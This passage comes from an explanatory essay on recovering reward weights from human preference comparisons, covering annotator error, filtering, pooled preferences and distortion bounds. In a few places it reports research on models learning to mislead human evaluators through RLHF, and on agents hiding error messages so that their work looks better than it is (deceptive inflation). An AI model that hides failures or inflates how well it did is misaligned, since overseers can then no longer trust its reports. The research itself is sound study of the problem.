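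Most answers also appear in only one comparison, so a reward dataset may have half as many comparisons as answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models. Chatbot Arena collected over 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model's score rests on thousands of votes. A reward network can learn scores only by treating similar answers alike. Sun and colleagues prove that the gaps between its scores approach the true gaps if the true scores vary smoothly enough and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The gaps are least reliable when one answer nearly always wins. An error of one percentage point in the predicted share of annotators who prefer an answer changes the gap by about 0.04 at an even split, but by about 0.5 when 98% of annotators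 agree.

### The medical conditions applied to annotators

| Condition in the medical methods | What comparison data offer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The records contain the outcomes that matter | Text and a choice, plus a test result for some code and mathematics | Fails for most prompts |
| Every option has some chance of being chosen | Both answers in full, whichever one the annotator picks | Holds for answers like those compared |
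| The decision-maker beats chance in every case | Averages of 70–80% in tests of factual accuracy, with doubts about some kinds of answer | Holds in part |
| Errors follow a known formula | A formula that fits roughly on average | Holds in part |
| Contrasts vary in different proportions | Accuracy, length and style that tend to move together | Fails unless developers design the pairs |
| The observer knows what the decision-maker acted on | The text, but not what the annotator believes about hidden work | Holds for self-contained answers, fails for much agent work |

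The second verdict is the most favourable because a comparison shows both answers, whereas doctors' records show the result of only one dose per patient. But annotators may never have compared answers like those a newer system writes. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, for example, uses answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that comparisons identify reward differences only in the region that the data cover. Kallus avoids this problem by assuming that both answers come from the starting model and that the trained model stays close to it.

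### Nobody records what an answer led to

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets, and an annotator chooses between a short warning and a longer explanation. The record contains only this choice, so nobody learns whether a reader took the painkiller or what happened next.

The radiation study estimated the effect of each dose by regression, so it needed the choices only to infer the weight. With a reward model, both the effects and the weight have to come from annotators' choices. If annotators think that longer explanations prevent twice as many mistakes as they really do, the scores will look as though annotators cared twice as much about preventing mistakes as they do. A reward model learns how good an answer seems to annotators, which combines what they value with what they expect to happen.

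Some tasks have measurable results that developers can reward directly, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that even the work on rule-based rewards stresses the need for human feedback elsewhere, for instance on the creativity, pace and plot of a story. As automatic checks replace human comparisons on measurable tasks, the remaining comparisons will increasingly come from the tasks least like the medical case.

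Developers also use language models as annotators. For the datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar, GPT-4 replaced human annotators. In a sample of 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80%. For ordinary text labelling in 14 papers, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models' agreement with human coders averaged 0.33, compared with 0.20 for crowd workers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

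But labels can be consistent and still biased. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to choose its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. More labels won't remove this bias, just as they wouldn't remove the doctor's pull towards Z in the earlier example. A reward model trained on these labels also recovers the labelling model's trade-offs, which may differ from any user's. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, although they had access to the strongest models.

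### How often annotators are right

To measure annotators' accuracy, researchers need pairs in which one answer is known to be better. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) made such pairs by inserting one to three factual errors, such as wrong dates or names, into one of two long answers. Annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and picked the answer without the inserted errors in 77% of the rest. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) used a language model's correctness grades as the standard. People's preferences matched those grades in 41 of 57 pairs (72%), and people saw no difference in another 39 pairs.

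Both figures measure agreement on one outcome. If an annotator prefers an answer with a wrong date because it explains the subject better, that may be the right trade-off.

People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 59% when they had first called an answer only slightly better. By the same calculation as for Chen and Liu's repeated risky choices, 68% agreement implies that people choose the answer they usually prefer, which may be wrong, 80% of the time.

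Agreement between people varies with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons in the MultiPref dataset. That is better than chance because the labels included ties, and random answers would disagree two thirds of the time if the three labels were equally common.

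None of these averages shows that annotators beat chance on every kind of comparison, for the same reason as with the doctors. If annotators were right 85% of the time on most pairs but only 30% on a difficult 15% of pairs, their overall accuracy would still be 77%, the same as in the test with inserted errors.

The pairs most likely to be difficult are those in which the worse answer looks better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators rewarded dense answers with many references, even when the references weren't credible or relevant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human advisers with language models. Arguing for the truth gave human advisers the clearest advantage, while a record of helpful advice made only the language models more persuasive. This suggests that people judging a model's answer may rely on cues that have little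 to do with its truth.

Training on human approval can make such pairs more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in question answering and programming, where researchers could check answers automatically. Training improved the models' ability to convince people more than it improved their correctness. An annotator who beats chance on today's answers may therefore not beat chance on the answers that the reward model later encourages. These studies make below-chance accuracy on some pairs plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

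### What filtering does to the labels

Published agreement scores can look much higher than these figures. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But they collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. Because the score describes only the filtered data, it is weak evidence of how often a typical annotator is right.

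A simpler filter shows what this does to the scores. Suppose three independent annotators judge each pair, and developers keep only the pairs on which all three agree. If each annotator prefers the first answer with probability p, the odds among the retained labels are

(p / (1 − p))³,

so the log-odds are exactly three times as large. A 70% preference becomes 93%. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is the same as tripling β, so every pair keeps its order. But if 60% of annotators fall for a persuasive wrong answer, 77% of the retained labels favour it.

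Filters can also remove the most useful comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) prioritized pairs with objective, uncontroversial answers and discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide. This is reasonable if the aim is clean labels, but an observer needs near ties to find a trade-off weight without relying on a formula for errors.

### If the error formula is wrong

Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. They assume that every answer has a true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Assuming a normal distribution instead gives a similar model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

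Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need either formula if they only want to rank answers. Suppose the accuracy of people's choices rises from 50% towards 100% as the gap in value between two answers grows, whatever the shape of the curve. Most choices for each pair then favour the better answer, so the ranking that agrees with the most choices is the true one, as in maximum score estimation. They call a reward model order consistent if it ranks answers as the true values do.

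The formal guarantee covers fewer cases than this argument because it requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of annotations. If annotators are right 77% of the time and the majority is always right, no model can agree with more than 77% of new annotations on average, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

Annotators are also more accurate when the answers differ more in value. If the values of answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, Sun and colleagues calculate that logistic annotators are right 67% of the time when β·s is 1 and 78% when it is 2. They therefore suggest comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in value. Such comparisons would also help determine the constant offsets between different prompts' scores, provided annotators can judge answers as different as a poem and a program against each other.

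Correct order is enough for choosing the best of several answers, but some decisions depend on the size of the gaps between their values. Suppose three results are worth 0, 1 and 1.5. A certain 1 is better than an even chance of 0 or 1.5, which is worth 0.75 on average. If the best result is worth 10 instead, the gamble is worth 5 on average and becomes the better choice, although the order is the same. Training with a drift penalty also depends on the gaps.

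Kallus recovers the gaps without choosing a formula. He assumes that one unknown curve turns gaps into choice probabilities for all pairs, and that the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the logistic curve implies that 84.5% prefer A to C, and the normal curve implies 85.3%. If 95% actually preferred A to C, neither curve would fit. With enough overlapping comparisons, the data determine both the curve and the gaps, up to scale.

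In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, the usual method, which assumes a logistic curve, did worse as Kallus moved the true curve away from that shape, while the best of his methods remained reliable. Results from a small test with a language model were similar but noisier. In both, he generated the choices from a known reward, so the results show the effect of assuming the wrong curve but don't measure how far real people's choices depart from the logistic one.

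The curve must still be the same for every pair. Kallus explains that if annotators only have to be right more than half the time on each pair, any two scores that always agree on which answer is better fit the data equally well. Luckett and colleagues' weights could still be recovered under this weak assumption because, with varied patients, few changes to the weights on measured outcomes would leave every decision the same. A neural network, however, can change the gaps between scores in countless ways without changing which answer scores higher.

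| Assumption about annotators' errors | What unlimited comparisons identify |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | The gap between any two linked answers, multiplied by β |
| One unknown rising curve for all pairs | The same gaps up to scale, if enough varied comparisons overlap |
| Right more than half the time on every pair | Which answer in each pair is better |
| None | How often annotators prefer one answer to the other |

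*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that developers can estimate how often one system's answers beat another's without the Bradley–Terry model. But a high win rate shows only that annotators prefer the first system's answers.

### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model can lose information that the weaker assumption would have preserved. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators can easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages take effort to notice. With 100 comparisons of each pair, one version of the example works out as follows:

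| Comparison | Choices for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60 |
| A against C | 60 |
| B against C | 88 |

The majority prefers the better answer in each pair. But when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total number of wins. A has 120 wins and B has 128 (40 against A and 88 against C), so the model wrongly ranks B first. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct the ranking. Maximum score would get the order right, because A, B, C matches 208 of the 300 choices and B, A, C matches only 188.

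In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are η + β·Δ, where Δ is the true gap in reward, β measures attention, and η is a pull towards one answer. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. If η can take any value, every set of rewards fits the data, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. If η is always zero, any rewards that order each pair the same way as the true rewards will fit.

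Xing tested the single-score assumption on 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 language models. He measured how much of the voting pattern is cyclic, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008). So a single score per model does not fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence to p = 0.06. Since the votes combine many users and prompts, differences between users could produce the same pattern.

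Precision varies between people. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope relating the true gap to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation companies could also record decision times, which would give developers more information about the size of a gap than a single choice does.

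### Features that move together

Suppose that every extra correct fact in a dataset's answers comes with 50 extra words. The annotators' choices then show only the combined value of one fact and 50 words. A reward model that scores answers by their facts and one that scores them by their length will predict these choices equally well, but only the second will reward padding. The three radiation doses posed the same problem.

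Each comparison has only two options, so developers have to rely on variation between pairs. *Search Arena* (2025) shows why ordinary data may not provide enough variation. Users preferred answers with more citations, but systems that retrieved more material from the web also cited more sources. Users may have preferred the citations, the better-informed answers, or both.

Tests of reward models can have the same flaw. In a benchmark called RewardBench, the better answers to mathematics questions had the result in a box, while the worse ones had it after the heading "Answer", so a model could score well by learning the formatting. Wang and colleagues report that the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench, while the best earlier scores on a newer benchmark, RM-Bench, were 70.1% overall and 56.1% on its hardest questions. Training on HelpSteer3-Preference raised the overall score to 82.4%.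 The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much models had relied on formatting.

Developers can deliberately create pairs of answers in which features vary separately. Inserting wrong dates into an answer changes its accuracy but hardly changes its length, while adding repetition mainly changes its length. A dataset with both kinds of pair would separate the coefficients on accuracy and length, but developers can only do this for features they think of. This is a bigger limitation for reward models than in medicine, where the researcher starts with a short list of outcomes, because a network that reads text can pick up any regularity in it.

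### Rated attributes in place of outcomes

A reward model is most like the medical case when its score is a weighted sum of a few rated attributes, such as accuracy and brevity. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to a 1973 paper by A. Springall, in which the Bradley–Terry score is a linear combination of known features. This model is Wang and Wang's regression with rating differences in place of outcome differences, so the coefficients give the weight in the same way. When there is only one weight to find, choices that are right more than half the time on every pair are again enough to confine w to a range.

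The ratings must measure things that matter to the user and leave out nothing important. It also helps if one group of people rates the attributes and another makes the comparisons, because an annotator who likes an answer may rate it highly on everything, which would make the attributes correlated. Ratings are still opinions, so a 4 out of 5 for accuracy doesn't measure how many errors a reader goes on to make.

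*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a study in which workers were told how much weight to give helpfulness and appropriate length, then asked which of two answers fitted those weights better. In the example it reproduces, the two weights were equal. An analyst could test the regression by checking whether it recovers w = 0.5 from the workers' choices, much as Abels and colleagues did with instructed language models. The study itself used the choices to evaluate answers, not to recover weights. It also paid workers one cent per comparison, which gave them little incentive to read carefully.

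### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Language models increasingly work as agents that run commands, search the web and edit files, and annotators may see only a summary or part of a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who forms a belief about what happened and then compares the expected values under that belief. The annotator's choices still follow the logistic formula, but they are based on incomplete information.

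In one of their examples, an agent tries to install software and can hide the error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, a failure with a visible error is worth 0, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −0.2 because the user wastes time finding out. An annotator who sees a clean log thinks there is a 65% chance of success, so they value it at

0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−0.2) = 0.58.

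With β = 3, human evaluators prefer the hidden failure to the honest one 85% of the time. So they are right in only 15% of such comparisons, even though they reason soundly from what they can see.

Standard training treats the 0.58 as the value of the hidden failure. Lang and colleagues prove that when the best policy under the learned scores isn't truly the best, it has at least one of two faults. It may make its work look better than it is, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may give up real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. For example, an agent overjustifies when it fills its logs with unnecessary detail to reassure the user. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

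Knowing the annotator's beliefs can help, as it did with the doctor who ignored heart tracings. If the annotator always takes a clean log to mean a 65% chance of one result and a 35% chance of another, the weighted average of the two results' values can be inferred from the choices. The separate values can be inferred only if other observations mix the two results in different proportions. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity sometimes disappears but is sometimes large enough to allow arbitrarily bad decisions. Modelling the beliefs improved performance in their small experiments, but developers would first have to find out what annotators believe.

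### What a comparison of unfinished work expresses

Annotators sometimes compare fragments of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each fragment, a sum called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a fragment leads. In their example, one car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another avoids a crash but gets scraped. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash.

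| What the annotator compares | Car about to crash | Car that escapes | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return: rewards so far | 0 | −1 | About to crash |
| Regret: shortfall from the best possible decisions | 100 | 0 | Escapes |
| Bootstrapped return: rewards so far plus expected future rewards | −100 | −1 | Escapes |

Knox and colleagues propose modelling human preferences with regret rather than partial return. The regret model better predicted the preferences they collected from people in a simple grid world, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that suited people's preferences better.

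They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't. One reason is that comparing partial returns of equal-length fragments can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. A robot should finish quickly if it loses 1 point per step and keep going if it gains 1, but both rewards rank equal-length fragments in the same order. Skalse and colleagues could recover the whole reward from fragments partly because they allowed comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including an empty one.

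Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that assuming annotators choose by regret works only if they understand the environment. Suppose a robot should reach a treasure on its right, but the annotator wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, and so prefers a step to the left. A learner that uses the true map and assumes the annotator chose by regret will conclude that something valuable is on the left.

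They recommend the third row of the table, where the learner estimates the reward and the annotator's expectations about the future as two separate functions. The learner then records the mistaken shortcut as an expectation rather than a goal. This works even if people choose by partial return. But the proof assumes that annotators expect the effects of any fragment to fade eventually, and it doesn't cover mistakes about what happened within the fragment.

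Another response is to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to follow the preference model that the learning algorithm assumes. It also tried adding 50 artificial comparisons to each dataset to address the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. With these additions, the learned rewards produced better-than-random behaviour significantly more often.

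The dispute between regret and partial return matters little for complete answers to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the two give the same choice probabilities when both fragments start in the same state, end in a terminal state and involve no chance. But a conversation often continues after the reply being judged. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators judged only the latest reply, after an average of 3.5 earlier turns. A clarifying question may have little value in itself but greatly improve later replies, so its score will depend on whether the annotator considered what would follow.

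## Annotators who weigh outcomes differently

Two annotators can disagree about which of two answers is better without either making a mistake. If one wants every detail and the other wants brevity, each may pick a different answer and be right by their own weights. A reward model trained on both annotators' choices gives each answer only one score, so it has to combine their preferences.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B by 0.2, and the other 40% prefer B by 2. B has the higher average value, by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.68. If everyone follows the logistic formula, A's share of the comparisons depends on β:

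| β | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing B | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 88% | 38% |
| 5 | 73% | over 99.9% | 44% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% | 59% |

In every row, both groups choose the answer they prefer more often than chance. But once β is above about 8, A wins most comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher even though it is the worse answer. At low β, the majority makes frequent mistakes, which show that its preference is weak. When annotators are more precise, this information is lost, because each choice counts as one vote however strong the preference behind it.

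Pooling can also produce a trade-off weight that no annotator holds. Suppose half the annotators have w = 0.9 and half have w = 0.1, all with β = 2. Together they choose an extra unit of Y 70% of the time, choose an extra unit of Z 70% of the time, and split evenly when gaining a unit of one means losing a unit of the other. A single annotator with w = 0.5 and β = 1.73 would produce the same three shares, so Wang and Wang's regression would return w = 0.5.

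A weight of 0.5 is a sensible compromise if everybody must get the same answer. But it works badly for a system that could answer each user differently, because half the users would get the wrong option whenever the break-even weight lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The pooled weight also moves towards that of the more consistent group. If the first group had β = 4 and the second β = 1, the two single-outcome choices would imply a pooled weight of 0.63.

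### What pooled training ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they had. They prove that when every pair of answers is equally common, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the rule that misranked Xing's three answers. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others.

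An answer's Borda count is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. It therefore reflects how highly people rank the answer, but not how much they gain from it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options of 0.8 or more were worth double their number half the time and nothing otherwise, so their average value was still their own number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which is 0.55 for the option worth 1 on average and 0.60 for the option worth 0.5. Pooled training therefore ranks the second option higher, although its average value is half as large.

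Their everyday example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms poorer ones.

Pooled comparisons rank answers correctly by average value if people's departures from that average are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because some people value the grant information far more than other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

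They looked for the effect in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
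|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that predict a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, which showed that the text was missing something that affected the scores. In another version, ranking answers by the pessimistic end of the spread cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. The standard model's rate was 25.1%, already better than 32.1%, so the improvement came from avoiding contested answers, not from estimating average value better.

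### How much value pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any system could achieve to the average utility of the system that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that everyone follows the logistic formula with the same β.

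If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. To see why, take β = 5 and suppose 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. Every pair of answers then splits the population almost exactly evenly, so the data can't show which answer is special. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

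Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, standard training has a distortion of at most the square of this bound:

| β | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

When drift is limited, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning keeps distortion to the unavoidable minimum in both settings. It seeks a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons.

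*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares standard training to a system that picks a random annotator for each question and copies that person's choice. The trained model gives everyone the same expected welfare as this system if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and the mix of questions is the same in training and later use.

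In the example with A and B, such a system gives answer A 44% of the time at β = 5, which achieves 12% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. At β = 20, it gives answer A 59% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when annotators make no errors, copying a random person can lose almost all of the possible improvement. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and most people lean slightly the other way. The losses were smaller in their real data, where copying random people's preferred choices lost 15.7% of the possible improvement in decisions about kidney allocation, 26.0% for language-model answers and 41.8% for trolley problems. The losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

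### What the records would have to contain

Luckett and colleagues could let the weight vary between patients because the records listed each patient's characteristics. Each patient also received their own treatment, so no treatment had to be a compromise between patients. To do the same with annotators, developers would need to know who made each comparison, have several judgments from each person, or record traits that predict what people value.

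*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous choices can't distinguish between three explanations for an even split: everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone would have said "neither" if the form had allowed it. Each explanation calls for a different response.

Asking the same person the same question twice separates random choice from lasting disagreement. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time about a trade of one unit of Y for one unit of Z, but the same annotator gives two different answers only 28% of the time. If everyone had w = 0.5, both figures would be 50%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures lasting disagreement exactly if a person's two answers are independent given their preferences. An annotator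 who remembers their first answer would make the gap too large. Developers have to offer "neither" as an option to find out how many people would choose it.

Repetition still can't show whether someone's usual answer is right, and Saravanan and colleagues accordingly don't claim that all persistent disagreement deserves respect.

More judgments per person help only if the training method keeps track of which judgments came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues point out that with many labelled comparisons from each person, the logistic model would recover that person's utilities up to a constant, and the distortion could fall to 1. But standard training and Nash learning don't use information about who made each choice, so their worst-case distortion can't fall below the same bound no matter how many comparisons each person makes.

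*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a dataset in which one person of every type labels every pair. Training on the pairs where all types agree then gives the right result. The reason is that the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are

exp(β × the sum of everyone's gaps),

so the unanimous pairs reveal the total gap. The cost is that training has to discard every pair on which people disagree. With three people from the majority in the first example and two from the minority, all five would agree on about 2% of pairs at β = 5, and on about six in a million at β = 20.

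### Rewards for individuals and groups

Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's choices and tested it on comparisons it hadn't seen:

| Decisions | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% |
| Language-model answers | 57 | 74.5% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% |

The language-model data came from 2,387 annotators, and the researchers reduced each answer to 15 features. Good predictions don't guarantee precise estimates. The researchers randomly split everyone's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation, but only 0.39 for language-model answers and 0.08 for trolley problems.

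If individual data are too sparse, developers can learn from groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer hidden types of user while training a separate policy for each type. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead use groups that developers define in advance from account information, which is closer to the medical approach. Their algorithm needs only one comparison per user:

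1. Keep a mix of answers for each group, and give each user a blend of the mixes for all the groups they belong to.
2. Show the user two answers and record which one they choose.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix towards answers that win.
4. Give more influence to groups whose mixes would have beaten the blend.

After enough comparisons, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the limit on drift allows that answer, the group's distortion approaches 1. Smaller groups need more total comparisons, about ten times as many for a group with 1% of users as for one with 10%. If the recorded traits are unrelated to preferences, the worst-case guarantee can't improve.

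Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the group method was only slightly better than no learning. In another test, a language model playing 16 personas rated answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The group method's advantage was larger there, with a distortion of 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random answers. The researchers generated the comparisons from the ratings in both tests, so neither test shows how well the method handles real people's errors.

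### Comparing strength of preference between people

All the claims about average value so far also depend on what we assume about each annotator's β. In the first example at β = 5, the minority chose B with log-odds of 10. That fits a gap of 2 if their β is 5, but it also fits a gap of 0.1 if their β is 100. With the smaller gap, A would have the higher average value, by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. Annotator identities and repeated judgments can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same choices.

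Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving everyone the same β, as do Brodkey and colleagues. Liu and colleagues note that most models of annotators with differing reliability let β vary from person to person. If β varies, averaging the fitted rewards gives some people more influence just because their choices are more consistent. The method that keeps only unanimous pairs has the same weakness, because it adds up each person's β times their gap.

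This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in the medical methods. A patient's best dose depends on how they weigh tumour control against liver safety, not on whether they care more about both than another patient does. A system that answers each user according to that user's own reward could also avoid the difficulty. Comparing how much different people care becomes necessary when a single answer or set of default behaviours has to serve people who disagree.

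*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, which puts everyone's preferences on a common scale. This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the poorer 20% of students would pay $5 to see information about grants and the other 80% would pay $2 to avoid it. The average is −$0.60, so the chatbot would again leave the grants out, even if the poorer students' $5 represented a much greater need.

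Giving more influence to stronger preferences also rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under pooled training with logistic choices, an annotator gains by choosing as though their preferences were stronger than they are. If everyone chooses without error, this incentive disappears, but the choices no longer contain information about how strong each preference is.

Even with comparable utilities, someone has to decide how to combine them. If one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 and another gives each of them 1, the first has the higher total but the second is better for the worse-off person. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to infer from a policymaker's past choices how they combine utilities, including the weight they give each person. When the policymaker is right with a fixed probability c above one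 half, the paper's upper bound on the number of choices needed is proportional to 1/(2c − 1)². The bound is therefore 25 times as high for a policymaker who is right 60% of the time as for one who is always right. The method assumes that each person's utilities are known and on a common scale.

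## What errors in the weights cost once a system optimises them

A wrong weight does harm only when it changes a decision. In the radiotherapy example, the higher dose is better for type A patients at any w below 0.625, so an analyst who estimates 0.55 when the true weight is 0.60 still recommends the right dose. Whether we need exact weights depends on how quickly decisions get worse as the estimate moves away from the truth.

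### Value consistency

Both medical papers prove that the loss from errors in the weights shrinks to zero as the number of patients grows. Luckett and colleagues and Wang and Wang define the value of a treatment rule as the average score, under the true weights, if every patient followed it. They show that the value of the estimated rule approaches the best possible value, a property called value consistency. The proofs rely on accurate estimates of both the weights and the outcomes, so the result depends on all the earlier assumptions.

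Wang and Wang's proof also limits each patient's loss. If the outcome regressions are correct, the loss is at most twice the error in w times the largest gap between Y and Z at any dose. Suppose the true weight is 0.60 and the analyst uses 0.65, so type A patients wrongly get the lower dose. The largest gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so the limit is 2 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.03, and the actual loss is 0.01.

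The average loss across many varied patients shrinks faster than the error, because a small error affects only patients whose options are nearly tied. Halving the error halves both the number of patients affected and the typical loss for each, so the average loss falls to about a quarter. Luckett and colleagues' simulations with a competence of 0.6 and a true weight of 0.25 follow this pattern. The typical error in the table combines the bias and spread of the estimates.

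| Patients | Typical error in w | Average score (best possible 1.90) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.82 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 1.86 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.88 | 0.02 |

In every row, the loss is about three times the square of the error. These are averages, though, and some datasets gave worse results. With 100 patients, the score had a standard deviation of 0.38 across datasets, and the estimated rule gave the wrong treatment to 12% of patients on average.

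With a continuous dose, the loss is also proportional to the squared error, because the score is nearly flat around the best dose. The formulas in Wang and Wang's simulations imply a loss of 2.25 times the squared error in w. For 100 patients and β = 0.15, the predicted score is 0.47 and the reported score is 0.48.

### A small error and a missing outcome

Suppose the available treatments offer every non-negative combination of Y and Z on the curve Y² + Z² = 1, and the true weight on Y is 0.6. For any weight w on Y, the best treatment has Y and Z in the ratio w to 1 − w.

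| Weight used | Y | Z | True score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.721 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.718 | 0.4% |
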